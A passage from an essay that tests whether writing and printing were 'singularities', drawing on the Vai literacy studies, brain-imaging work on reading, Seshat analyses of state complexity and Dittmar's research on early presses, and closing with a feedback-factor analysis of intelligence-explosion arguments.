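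They then tested a narrower idea, that reading makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to define words, distinguish an object from its name, reason from syllogisms and explain what was wrong with ungrammatical sentences. Vai readers had a consistent advantage only in explaining the grammatical mistakes. People who did well on one task were hardly more likely than others to do well on the rest, so there was no sign of a single "awareness of language" that literacy could have raised. Vai men who write letters often argue about whether a phrase is proper Vai, which explains the readers' advantage in grammar.

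After a year of mostly negative results, Scribner and Cole changed their approach. They watched what people did with the script and designed tests that called on similar skills in a new setting. They started with letters, which taxis carried between villages. Vai readers exchanged between one and forty a month. A good letter opened by announcing its purpose, because the reader could not ask the writer what it was. One farmer said the writer must first make the reader understand that he is being informed through words.

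To test whether this habit carried over to speech, the researchers taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. Each person then explained the game to someone who had never seen it and dictated a letter about it for someone far away. Vai readers gave much more information than non-readers in both the letter and the spoken explanation, and almost always began by saying what sort of game it was. Among the readers, those with more experience of the script did more to set the scene.

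Another test was based on the difficulty of reading Vai. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they hear something that makes sense. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences with pauses either between words or between syllables, and tested whether people could repeat and understand them. Readers had no advantage when the pauses fell between words, but when the pauses fell between syllables, experienced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

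Picture puzzles gave a similar result. The Vai words for chicken (*ti-ye*) and paddle (*laa*) combine, with some sound changes, into the word for waterside. Readers who were shown the two pictures and asked what place they made were usually right. Non-readers solved such puzzles about half the time, and found those that needed several sound changes very difficult.

| Task | Related activity | Result for readers of Vai |
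|---|---|---|
| Sorting and verbal reasoning | Schoolwork | No significant difference from non-readers |
| Definitions, syllogisms, names and objects | None obvious | No consistent advantage |
| Explaining grammatical errors | Arguing about proper Vai in letters | Better |
| Explaining a board game | Writing letters | Much better |
| Understanding sentences broken into words | Ordinary listening | No advantage |
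| Understanding sentences broken into syllables | Decoding a script without spaces | Better, for experienced readers |
| Picture puzzles | Combining syllables | Better |

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy does affect thought, but mainly in the skills people use when they read and write. They described literacy as a set of practices, meaning recurring activities in which people use a technology and a body of knowledge to reach a goal. For example, writing letters to absent relatives trains people to explain things to someone who isn't there, but it doesn't train them in formal logic, because they don't practise logic by writing letters.

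The men in the study were not randomly assigned to learn the script, and those who enjoyed explaining things may have been keener to take up letter-writing. The same objection applies to the link between experience and performance among readers. The negative results are harder to dismiss, because a general change in reasoning large enough to count as a new kind of mind should have shown up among 700 people.

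A more serious limit is that the Vai did little with their script. Of the readers interviewed, 78 per cent had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. People seldom circulated texts, so hardly anyone read to learn something new, and Scribner and Cole rarely found an essay that argued for a position. They accepted that skills might become more general in a society where people use writing for many different purposes. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that learning a script transforms the mind by itself, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a lifetime spent among books.

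### Educated people without a page

Cole and Griffin collected evidence that highly educated people often don't reason well when they have nothing to write on. This counts against the idea that a lifetime of reading changes thinking in general, because such a change should help people reason even without writing materials.

In a 1965 experiment, people had to judge whether seeding clouds causes rain. If it rains on 30 of 50 days with seeding and on 18 of 30 days without it, the rate is 60 per cent in both cases, so seeding makes no difference. Working this out requires all four counts, including the dry days without seeding, which are the easiest to forget. When participants learned about the days one at a time, fewer than one in five reached the right conclusion. When they saw the same information in a two-by-two table, almost everyone did.

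The table, a product of literate culture, made a huge difference. But the people who failed without it were literate too, so literacy had not enabled them to build such a table in their heads.

Memory experiments support the same conclusion. People who hear that a canary is in a cage and that the cage is on a table often later believe they were told that the canary was on the table, which is a correct inference but was never stated. University students make this mistake, and Cole's team found that literate adults in Liberia made it as often as those who could not read.

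Even pencil and paper help only if people use them at the right time. Observers who filled in a rating form while watching a group described people's behaviour accurately. Ratings made after a short delay depended more on which words seemed to go together, such as "friendly" and "helpful", than on what anyone had done.

Cole and Griffin compare testing people in this way to testing hunters without their weapons. A hunter with a rifle kills more deer in a month than one with a bow, but nobody would look for that difference by testing them unarmed. Each weapon may still teach a skill that remains without it, since an archer has to learn to get closer to the deer. The letter-writer's habit of setting the scene is a skill of this kind.

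### The critics and Goody's reply

Anthropologists also criticized the literacy thesis. Ruth Finnegan, who had studied storytelling among the Limba of Sierra Leone, argued in the 1970s that people without writing compose subtle literature and reflect on language, both of which the thesis tended to credit to writing. Her examples rule out a sharp divide in which only people with writing reflect, but they don't show that writing makes no difference.

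Brian Street objected to the view that literacy has effects of its own, which he called the "autonomous model". In the Iranian village where he worked in the 1970s, men who had learned to read in a Qur'anic school adapted the skill to keep accounts in the fruit trade. Their gains depended on the trade as well as on literacy. In a 1992 article on the "implosion" of the thesis, John Halverson examined Goody's claims one by one. He accepted that writing preserves and spreads ideas, but found no good evidence that logical thought depends on it, since people can also notice contradictions in conversation.

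By 1968, Goody had already softened his claim, preferring to speak of the "implications" of literacy instead of its "consequences", which sounded too automatic. He later replied to the Vai research that he had been writing about what societies build up over many generations, which could not be expected to show up in tests of individuals who had spent a few weeks learning a script. Vai readers had a script but no libraries and no tradition of written argument to join.

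This is a fair answer, and it makes the thesis more plausible, but it shifts the claim from individuals to societies. If the important effects of writing lie in libraries and traditions, the individual reader's mind is no longer the main evidence. Charles Bazerman's *The Writing of Social Organization and the Literate Situating of Cognition* (2006) develops Goody's work in this direction, arguing that taking part in literate groups and institutions shapes people's attention and thought even more deeply than the original thesis proposed. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, because joining a court, a university or a church changes much more about a person's life than how often they read.

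Researchers have not settled how written tools support thought. In her encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, Giardino (2025) calls a better account a major aim of current research. She describes one recent proposal, "enculturation", in which people put older brain circuits to new uses such as reading and mathematics. There is direct evidence on this reuse of brain circuits.

### What reading does to the brain

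Humans have not evolved brain circuits for reading because too few people could read, for too short a time. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) note in *The reading brain* that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so learners must retune visual networks that evolved for something else. In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words.

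The most cited comparison is by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who in 2010 scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In the better readers, written words produced a stronger response in the word form area and in other visual regions. Reading also strengthened the response to speech in a region that processes speech sounds. Most of these differences appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults. *Left-Lateralized Contributions of Saccades to Cortical Activity*, a study of word recognition, treats the effects on both written and spoken language as established.

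The word form area responded slightly less to faces in good readers, which hinted at a loss, but later studies make a serious one look unlikely. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. A patch that responded to words appeared as the children learned their letters, while responses to other things stayed largely stable. In a 2019 study of adults in northern India, Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues also found that learning to read did not destroy existing visual responses.

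Readers and non-readers also differ in schooling, income and much else, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of literacy. Training studies avoid some of this problem by following the same people over time. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, scanned illiterate adults in India before and after six months of reading lessons. Activity in the visual cortex became more closely linked with activity in deeper parts of the brain that help direct sight and attention. The links strengthened most in the people whose reading improved most.

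About 6.2 million adults in Germany cannot read and write properly despite several years of school. They are the reverse of the Vai, with schooling but little literacy, so changes that follow when they learn to read are unlikely to be delayed effects of school. Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013), in *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 20 such adults who took an intensive course, 10 who did not and 14 ordinary readers. The response that appears about a sixth of a second after a written word grew only in the trained group. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* (2020) compared brain scans of 20 adults from the same population with those of 20 ordinary readers. After training, some of the differences between the groups in how brain regions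 worked together at rest had reversed.

These samples are small, but the studies consistently indicate that learning to read changes the brain, even in adults. It doesn't follow that readers are more intelligent. The clearest changes are in seeing written words and hearing the sounds of speech, the skills that reading exercises. This fits the Vai results, where practice in combining syllables helped people understand broken-up speech.

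Evidence for a broader physical change is thin. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?*, a 2024 review, counted neurons in part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in the brains of men who had died without dementia. Men with at least eight years of schooling had no more neurons there than men with four years or fewer. The review also mentions a scanning study that found more grey matter in several regions in people who had learned to read as adults than in people who could not read. But more grey matter doesn't necessarily mean more neurons, because existing neurons may have grown more connections.

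### How large a change?

People can do some things with a written page that are almost impossible without one. The gain can be very large, as the cloud-seeding table shows, but it is limited to particular tasks and notations. Without the page, readers keep a few practised skills and a brain better tuned to words and speech sounds. Schooling has wider effects on test results, though these may partly reflect familiarity with tests.

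The differences between people who could read and people who could not are unlike the gap between people and animals that Vinge used as his comparison. No animal can plan a voyage or prove a theorem. But on every task that Scribner and Cole gave the Vai, including those where readers had the greatest advantage, some people who could not read scored highly. With this much overlap between the groups, readers did not have a new kind of mind.

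The evidence is weakest for the scribes of Mesopotamia, who matter most to the claim about writing, because nobody can test them. They trained for years in schools and used writing for accounts, contracts, mathematics and literature, so their skills may well have been broader than those of a Vai letter-writer. Even if writing had a large effect on how scribes thought, very few people were scribes. Most inhabitants of a Sumerian city never learned to read, so writing could change their lives only through what the scribes and their employers did with it.

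## Did writing and printing change what societies could do?

Writing may have made whole societies more capable even if it did little for the reasoning of individual readers. An official with written accounts could tax people he had never met, and a printer could reach readers in many towns with the same pamphlet. It is harder to show that writing or printing caused such changes, because the societies that adopted them were usually already growing and reorganising.

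### What people first used writing for

Archaeologists have found roughly 6,000 tablets and fragments in proto-cuneiform, most at Uruk. *Archaic Bookkeeping* (1993), by Hans Nissen, Peter Damerow and Robert Englund, describes them as overwhelmingly administrative. About 85 per cent are accounts, nearly all the others are lists of words that trainee scribes copied, and none contains a story or an argument. One tablet from about 3100 BCE records some 135,000 litres of barley over 37 months, along with signs that read "Kushim", perhaps the name of the official responsible.

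The historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto overstates the case when he says, in a review quoted in Language Log's *The Origin(s) of Writing*, that writing began by serving "humdrum purposes" like these in every known case. The earliest surviving Chinese texts record questions that kings put to their ancestors about harvests, illness and war. Chinese officials may also have kept accounts on bamboo, which would have rotted.

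Egyptians, like the scribes of Mesopotamia, took centuries to begin writing continuous prose. Their oldest known writing includes bone and ivory tags from a tomb at Abydos, which probably named the places that goods came from. The first known complete sentence in hieroglyphs, on a seal from the tomb of King Peribsen, dates from about 2700 BCE, some five centuries after the tags.

Few people could read during this time. John Baines and Christopher Eyre estimated in 1983 that about 1 per cent of Egyptians were literate in the age of the pyramids. Alphabets were easier to learn, but in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) the historian William Harris put literacy even in classical Athens at no more than about 15 per cent. These are informed guesses, since nobody in either society counted readers.

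Writing became more useful as people applied it to new tasks. *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022) summarises the account in Jack Goody's later work. Merchants outside the temples and palaces began to use credit and hold shares in ventures, which would hardly have been possible without documents. Officials recorded who owned land and which land was taxable. Rulers issued written laws, and courts developed to apply them. Goody thought that bureaucratic states need writing, but not that every state does.

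Writing also made long-distance reports more reliable. In 414 BCE Nicias, who commanded the Athenian forces in Sicily, sent a letter home because he did not trust messengers to repeat his words accurately. He could do this only because Greeks had been using writing for centuries, and the Mesopotamian uses that Goody describes also took many centuries to develop.

### Cities and officials came first

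Complex societies appeared before writing in the Near East, which is evidence against the idea that writing created them. Tell Brak, in what is now Syria, covered about 130 hectares by the middle of the fourth millennium BCE, and Uruk was already a large city when its officials made the first tablets.

Administration is older than writing too. In a palace at Arslantepe, in eastern Turkey, archaeologists found more than 2,000 broken clay sealings from the centuries just before 3000 BCE. Officials there ran a central store without writing. They closed containers and storeroom doors with clay and pressed their seals into it. When someone broke a sealing to take goods out, the officials kept the pieces, apparently as a record of who had withdrawn what.

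Cities and officials existed before writing, so writing cannot have been their origin. It may still have later allowed states to grow larger or last longer.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to work out the usual order across the world. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages, which they used as a rough guide to how the cultures descended from one another. They estimated how readily a society gained or lost one trait depending on whether it already had another. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community.

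Writing and statehood each seemed to make the other more likely. Societies that were already states adopted writing at an estimated rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for other societies. Societies that already had writing became states at an estimated rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for those without it. Only the comparison within each pair matters, because the units depend on the length of the tree's branches. States that had writing almost never lost it.

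Taxation seems to have come before writing. The estimated rate at which untaxed societies adopted writing was zero, which fits the theory that officials adopted writing to record who had paid. But Opie and Atkinson had tax data for only 83 societies, and they warn that this result is less certain than the others.

Opie and Atkinson's model doesn't directly represent borrowing, although most societies that have writing borrowed it from a neighbour, a conqueror or a missionary, often along with other institutions. When they reran the model assuming that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had none of these traits, they found the same pattern. Still, evidence mostly from societies that borrowed their scripts can't show what happened in the few places where people invented writing.

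### A state run on knotted cords

By the early sixteenth century, the Inca ruled perhaps ten million people along some 4,000 kilometres of western South America. They had no script, and their officials kept records on khipus, knotted cords that hung from a main cord.

Most khipus that researchers can read contain numbers in base ten. To record 238, an official tied two knots in the hundreds position, three in the tens position below it, and a long knot with eight turns at the bottom. The colour and position of a cord could indicate what the official was counting. Runners carried khipus along the roads to specialists, who read them out.

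Officials also used khipus to pass totals up a chain of command. In 2005, Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine analysed khipus from Puruchuco, near modern Lima, and found that numbers on some added up to numbers on others. A local official could therefore have reported to a superior, who combined the figures with those from elsewhere. Accountants at Uruk similarly added up entries from several tablets on a larger one.

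The Inca ran a very large state without written language, but they kept records with khipus, so their example doesn't show that such a state can do without records. The political scientist James C. Scott, quoted by Kohler and colleagues, finds it almost impossible to imagine even the earliest states "without a systematic technology of numerical record keeping". Khipus and proto-cuneiform tablets both meet that description, which doesn't require connected prose.

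If record-keeping was what mattered, the better candidate for a singularity is external memory, not writing. That claim is more plausible, but the change is harder to date. Near Eastern farmers were using clay tokens thousands of years before writing appeared at Uruk, and officials at Arslantepe kept sealings. Each method recorded somewhat more than the last, with no obvious point at which a new era began.

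Writing also mattered less to the size of societies in Mesoamerica than the Near Eastern cases might suggest. Gary Feinman and David Carballo compared large centres there between 1250 BCE and 1520 CE and found no clear relationship between a society's size and whether it had writing (Field Museum, *Writing is not present in all "complex" societies*, 2022). Elaborate writing was more common where a single ruler dominated. Classic Maya texts, for example, mostly carried messages among people of high rank, and many were on monuments that could not be moved.

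Feinman and Carballo had to infer how each society was governed from palaces, burials and settlement layouts, so their political categories are uncertain. But their finding gives another reason why writing might accompany powerful states. A ruler may commission inscriptions because he is already powerful, in which case writing displays his power without doing much to create it.

### Writing and the size of states

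The largest comparisons use Seshat, a database of past societies that researchers began building in 2011. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used it to study 30 areas, three from each of ten world regions. Research assistants worked with historians and archaeologists to record 51 features of the societies in each area at hundred-year intervals, which produced 414 entries.

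The team combined the features into nine characteristics. Four describe a society's scale: its population, its territory, the size of its largest city and its levels of hierarchy. The others are government, infrastructure, money, information systems such as writing, and the kinds of texts people produced.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measurements that accounts for the most variation. One combination accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed strongly to it. They also tried to predict each characteristic from the other eight in regions they had left out of the calculation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the predictions scored 0.84 for population and 0.59 for information systems.

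Societies with writing therefore tended to be large and hierarchical, with many officials. This analysis can't show which characteristic came first, because it ignores the chronological order of the entries. The combined score can't measure writing's effects either, since writing and texts are two of its nine components.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, also examined the second-best combination, which accounts for another 6 per cent of the variation. It gives positive weight to writing, money and texts, and negative weight to territory, population and the size of the largest city. A society's score therefore rises when record-keeping and money develop faster than size, and falls when size grows faster.

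As overall complexity increased, the average score on this second measure fell, then rose, then fell again. Shin and colleagues concluded that societies first grow mainly in size, then mainly in their ability to process information, then mainly in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. Kohler and colleagues later gave the sizes of some societies near each threshold.

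| Societies near each point | Scale Threshold | Information Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What takes the lead afterwards | Information processing | Growth in size |
| Average population | About 48,000 | About 300,000 |
| Median population | About 23,000 | About 87,000 |
| Average size of largest city | About 9,400 | About 14,000 |
| Example | Iceland, about 1000 CE | Latium, around Rome, about 700 BCE |

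This is the closest thing to quantitative support for the claim that writing was a singularity. On this account, societies can reach tens of thousands of people with human memory and simple aids, but may need better records to grow much further. A society that had crossed the second threshold might then count as a new kind of organisation, as the "phase transition" definition requires. When the study came out, Washington State University's *Information drove development of early states* quoted Kohler as saying there is "a fundamental relationship" between how societies process information and how large they can become.

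The Kansai region of Japan is one example of the pattern. It was just short of the Information Threshold in about 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, a script from China and the beginnings of a formal law code. The dominant clan's territory also grew a great deal in the fifth and sixth centuries. Shin and colleagues presume that better administration helped make this possible, but the expansion began before several of the advances they list.

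### What the thresholds leave open

The second measure compares the growth of information processing with the growth of size, so the score can rise while societies are still getting larger. The average population near the Information Threshold is about six times the average near the Scale Threshold, so societies evidently kept growing between the two. It is unclear how much their limited records held them back.

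The measure also combines writing with money, which has almost as much weight, and with government and infrastructure, which contribute a little. If coins and a professional bureaucracy helped a state to expand, the expansion would count as an effect of "information processing" even if writing had played no part.

Shin and colleagues found the thresholds by looking at graphs, without formally testing for them. Two years later, Kohler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, called the model tentative and the analysis "somewhat crude". They also proposed a better test, which nobody had yet run. If poor record-keeping limits growth, societies without good records should grow more slowly as they approach the Scale Threshold, then faster after their record-keeping improves.

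Cuzco, the Inca capital, is the only one of the six areas in the Americas that crossed the Information Threshold, and it did so with a very low score for information processing. It looks like a counterexample to the pattern, but the archaeologist Steven Wernke objects that Seshat's categories assume that signs stand for speech, which khipus probably don't. If coders gave khipus credit for what Inca officials did with them, Cuzco would fit the pattern better, but the pattern would then be about records in general and would no longer support a claim about writing in particular.

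Most of the other American societies never reached the Scale Threshold, and Shin and colleagues suggest that this is why so few of them developed writing. They think a lack of large pack animals may have kept these societies small. If they are right, the absence of writing was a result of small size, not its cause.

The societies in the Seshat database form two clusters, one simple and one complex, with fewer in between, which might also suggest a break. *The two types of society*, an analysis by Miranda and Freeman, found five groups that fall into two broad types, with one group bridging the gap. But Shin and colleagues traced the clustering in their own analysis largely to how the database was put together. Areas enter it at different dates and levels of complexity, which can create a cluster even if societies develop smoothly.

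Independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical history, found sixteen works on the evolution of social complexity. Eight were quantitative, and six of those used the Seshat database, so a mistake in how Seshat treats writing could affect most of the quantitative results.

The newest analysis, *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026), also uses Seshat. It treats each area's history as an average tendency plus random variation. Societies tended to grow larger and get better at processing information. For Latium, the model shows an unusually rapid increase in size around 100 BCE and a sharp improvement in information processing about a century later. Romans had been writing for centuries by then, so the expansion of their empire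 seems to have prompted better administration at least as much as the reverse. Bae and colleagues say that a causal explanation would need further evidence.

### Eisenstein, Johns and the printed page

Printing is easier to study than writing because it spread quickly and printed works carry dates. The best-known case for its importance is the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's. *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) argues that printing changed intellectual life by spreading texts more widely, making copies more alike and preserving what earlier scholars had found.

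Before printing, scholars often had to travel from library to library, and each new handwritten copy could add mistakes. With printed books, an astronomer could compare several sets of tables side by side. Readers far apart could discuss the same page, and a printer could correct errors in the next edition. Eisenstein thought that this "fixity" let knowledge accumulate, whereas earlier revivals of learning had faded as manuscripts decayed or disappeared.

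Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that presses alone did not make texts reliable. Early printers made errors, corrected pages partway through a run and reprinted one another's work without permission. In 1610, for example, a Frankfurt publisher reissued Galileo's book on his telescope discoveries with poor copies of his pictures of the Moon. Readers could trust a printed book only after printers, booksellers and scholars had spent generations working out ways to police the trade.

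The two historians debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, but their positions are partly compatible. Johns didn't dispute that printing eventually had large effects, only that they followed automatically from the machine. If he is right, Gutenberg's press is a poor choice for dating a break, because the habits and institutions that made printing so useful came later.

### How many more books?

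*Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), by Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, estimates how many books western Europe produced. For manuscripts, it starts from the number that survive and allows for losses. For printed books, it multiplies the number of editions by the likely number of copies in each.

| Century | Manuscripts (millions) | Printed books (millions) | Total compared with previous century |
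|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 | | 2.3 times |
| 14th | 2.7 | | 1.6 times |
| 15th | 5.0 | 12.6 | 6.4 times |
| 16th | | 217 | 12 times |
| 17th | | 532 | 2.4 times |
| 18th | | 984 | 1.8 times |

The early totals are uncertain. Derricourt puts printed output before 1500 at only eight or nine million copies, from about 1,000 print shops. But sixteenth-century printers produced about forty times as many books as fifteenth-century scribes, so no reasonable correction would eliminate the increase.

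Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, also cites estimates that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. After that, it changed much more slowly. English prices stayed at about a third of their earlier level until the late eighteenth century, while Dutch prices fell from a third to a sixth.

Printing caused an overwhelming departure from the earlier trend in the supply of books, but the faster growth lasted about 150 years. After 1600, output grew about as much from one century to the next as it had in the last centuries of manuscripts. Because printing didn't permanently raise the growth rate, it would fall short of Hanson's standard even if books were the whole economy.

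### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Dittmar looked for economic effects of printing by comparing the later populations of 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 with those of cities that had none. Income figures don't exist for most of these cities, so he used population as a sign of prosperity, since people tended to move to towns that offered work.

He reports that cities with early presses grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. In one of his main regressions, the gain is about 21 per cent more people by 1600. This regression controls for each city's size, its access to the sea or a river, whether it was a capital or had a university, and how well local institutions protected property. The same cities had grown no faster than others in the century before, which suggests printers had not simply chosen places that were already growing quickly.

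Printed business manuals may explain part of the gain. From the 1480s, printers produced many arithmetic books that taught future merchants to convert currencies and to calculate interest and shares of profit. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so most of the benefit went to places near a press. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo, in Spain, cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

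Ports gained far more than other cities, and inland cities with early presses had no clear advantage. This makes sense if manuals were most useful to people in long-distance trade, and it suggests that printing mainly helped places that already had another advantage. But Dittmar's comparison includes only 16 ports with early presses, so a few unusual cities could strongly influence the result.

### The distance from Mainz

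Printers might still have chosen cities whose good prospects don't appear in the data. To deal with this, Dittmar used an accident of geography, each city's distance from Mainz. Casting durable metal type required a particular mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and at first only a few men in Mainz knew the secret. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg and his partners, or with their former apprentices. They moved outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early.

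This lets Dittmar separate the effect of the press from whatever attracted a printer to a city:

1. He predicts how likely each city was to have a press by 1500 from its distance to Mainz, along with its other known features.
2. He checks whether cities that were more likely to get a press because of their location grew faster after 1500.
3. He attributes the extra growth to printing, on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected growth in no other way.

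The argument depends on the third step, which Dittmar's checks support. Distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with city growth before printing, with city size in 1500 or with the presence of a university. Dittmar also repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant result for any of them.

The estimate from this method is much larger than the simple one. It implies that an early press made a city almost 80 per cent bigger by 1600, and that printing accounted for about two-thirds of all city growth in that century. That share is hard to believe. The estimate is also very imprecise, since its 95 per cent range runs from almost no effect to more than a tripling. It supports the view that printing helped cities grow, but gives little indication of how much.

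Something other than printing could also have changed around Mainz after 1500. The city lies on the Rhine, along the main trade route between Italy and the Low Countries, and the Reformation began in Germany. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin also used distance from Mainz, and estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. If so, printing changed what societies could do by helping people to organise a mass religious movement. Its economic effect is then harder to isolate, because religious change brought new schools to some cities and war to others.

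War may explain why the advantage faded in places. In a comparison without the other controls, cities with early presses were 20 percentage points ahead in growth by 1600 but only 7 points ahead by 1800. Armies had devastated many German printing cities during the Thirty Years' War. Dittmar considers this warfare related to the press because printed propaganda had helped divide Catholics from Protestants.

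Whether a city had a press is also a coarse measure of printing. According to a later summary of research from LSE, some cities had one printer with a local monopoly, while others had several competing printers. Two cities with the same entry in Dittmar's data could therefore have had very different supplies of books.

### Why the wider economy barely moved

Some cities grew faster, but economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per person in the economy as a whole. The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that the effect was too small to measure, because books were such a tiny part of what people bought that a two-thirds fall in their price saved the average household very little. Joel Mokyr thinks that printing made existing knowledge much easier to find, but he also judges its effect on the whole economy to have been small.

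Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* that productivity in England did not grow before about 1600, well over a century after William Caxton set up the country's first printing press in 1476. Growth was then modest until the industrial revolution.

Dittmar compares the puzzle to the late twentieth century, when computers spread for years before economists could see any effect on productivity. He thinks national figures miss benefits that printing brought to particular places. Another possibility is that much of the benefit to those places came at the expense of others. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so towns grew only by attracting migrants. If a press in Strasbourg drew merchants who would otherwise have settled elsewhere, Strasbourg would have grown without adding to Europe's overall growth. Dittmar found no sign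 that presses held back cities without them, but such an effect is difficult to rule out.

Chinese officials published the Confucian classics from carved woodblocks between 932 and 953, and a large commercial book trade followed. China then had cheap printed books for some eight centuries before industrialisation began in Britain. Woodblocks differed from Gutenberg's press, and Chinese readers and rulers used books differently from their European counterparts. But the delay is hard to explain if cheap books were enough to transform an economy.

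## Did the gains feed further gains?

A technology can cause an intelligence explosion only if it improves the ability that produces the next improvement. Good's argument about machines that design better machines depends on this, and many useful inventions don't qualify. A printed arithmetic book that helps a merchant price his cloth makes him richer and may make his city larger, but it doesn't feed further improvement unless some reader goes on to improve arithmetic, printing or another tool for thinking. The feedback also has to be strong enough, because a chain of inventions that each lead to others can still die out.

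### How a loop levels off

Yudkowsky gave an example of a feedback loop that dies out in a 2008 blog debate with Hanson, which his institute republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). An optimizing compiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose a programmer runs one on its own code and it becomes 20 per cent faster. Normally the gains stop there, because a faster compiler with the same tricks produces the same code. But suppose the original ran out of time before trying all its tricks. The new version can try 20 per cent more of them in the same time, and if the gain is proportional to the number tried, it can make the compiler 24 per cent faster than the original. The next two versions reach 24.8 and 24.96 per cent, and the gain approaches 25 per cent without ever passing it.

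Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added: 20 percentage points, then 4, then 0.8, then 0.16. The feedback factor, k, is therefore 0.2. For a first gain a and any k between 0 and 1, the rounds add up to:

total gain = a / (1 − k)

Here that is 20 / 0.8, or 25. If k is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the first, and the total grows steadily without limit. If k stays above 1, each round adds more than the one before. The table sets the first gain at 1.

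| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | About 138,000 | None |

Whether k is 0.9 or 1.1 makes an enormous difference over a hundred rounds. But over ten rounds the totals are 6.5 and 15.9, and a historian who could measure improvements only roughly might struggle to tell the two apart.

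In practice k is unlikely to stay constant, because people tend to make the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a pessimistic case in which performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of effort would yield a gain of 6. Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the gain to only about 6.000003, so the loop would end almost immediately.

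The same paper explains k with the first nuclear reactor, where k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. The neutron count rose and then levelled off after every stage except the last, when it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then k was 1.0006.

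The doubling took as long as two minutes because the pile depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. k determines whether a process runs away, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes.

For inventions, a round can take a very long time. With a k of 1.1 and rounds of a century, the number of new improvements per century would double only about every 730 years, not much faster than Hanson's farming economy, which doubled every 900 years. Writing could therefore have had a k above 1 without causing anything that people at the time would have called an explosion.

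Evidence that people invented more after they could write is compatible with a k below 1. A nuclear pile with k below 1 keeps a steady level of neutrons if something supplies fresh ones from outside. Similarly, suppose that people have S original ideas per century for reasons unconnected with earlier inventions, and that each idea leads on average to k more. They will then produce S / (1 − k) ideas per century. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 would make invention five times as fast, and it would stay at that rate without accelerating further.

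### Spending a gain or reinvesting it

A technology can help people produce more without starting a lasting cycle of further gains. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four-fifths of the interest every year, his holdings grow by 4 per cent a year and double in about 18 years.

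Yudkowsky tells the two cases apart by imagining $10,000 falling from the sky and asking how much it would raise the man's later income. He applied this test to computer chips because people often said that chip designers already used computers to make better computers. He guessed that the number of transistors on a chip would double every 19 months instead of every 18 if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and every 17 months if they had computers from 2018. If so, the feedback was weak. He admitted that he didn't work in the industry. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together.

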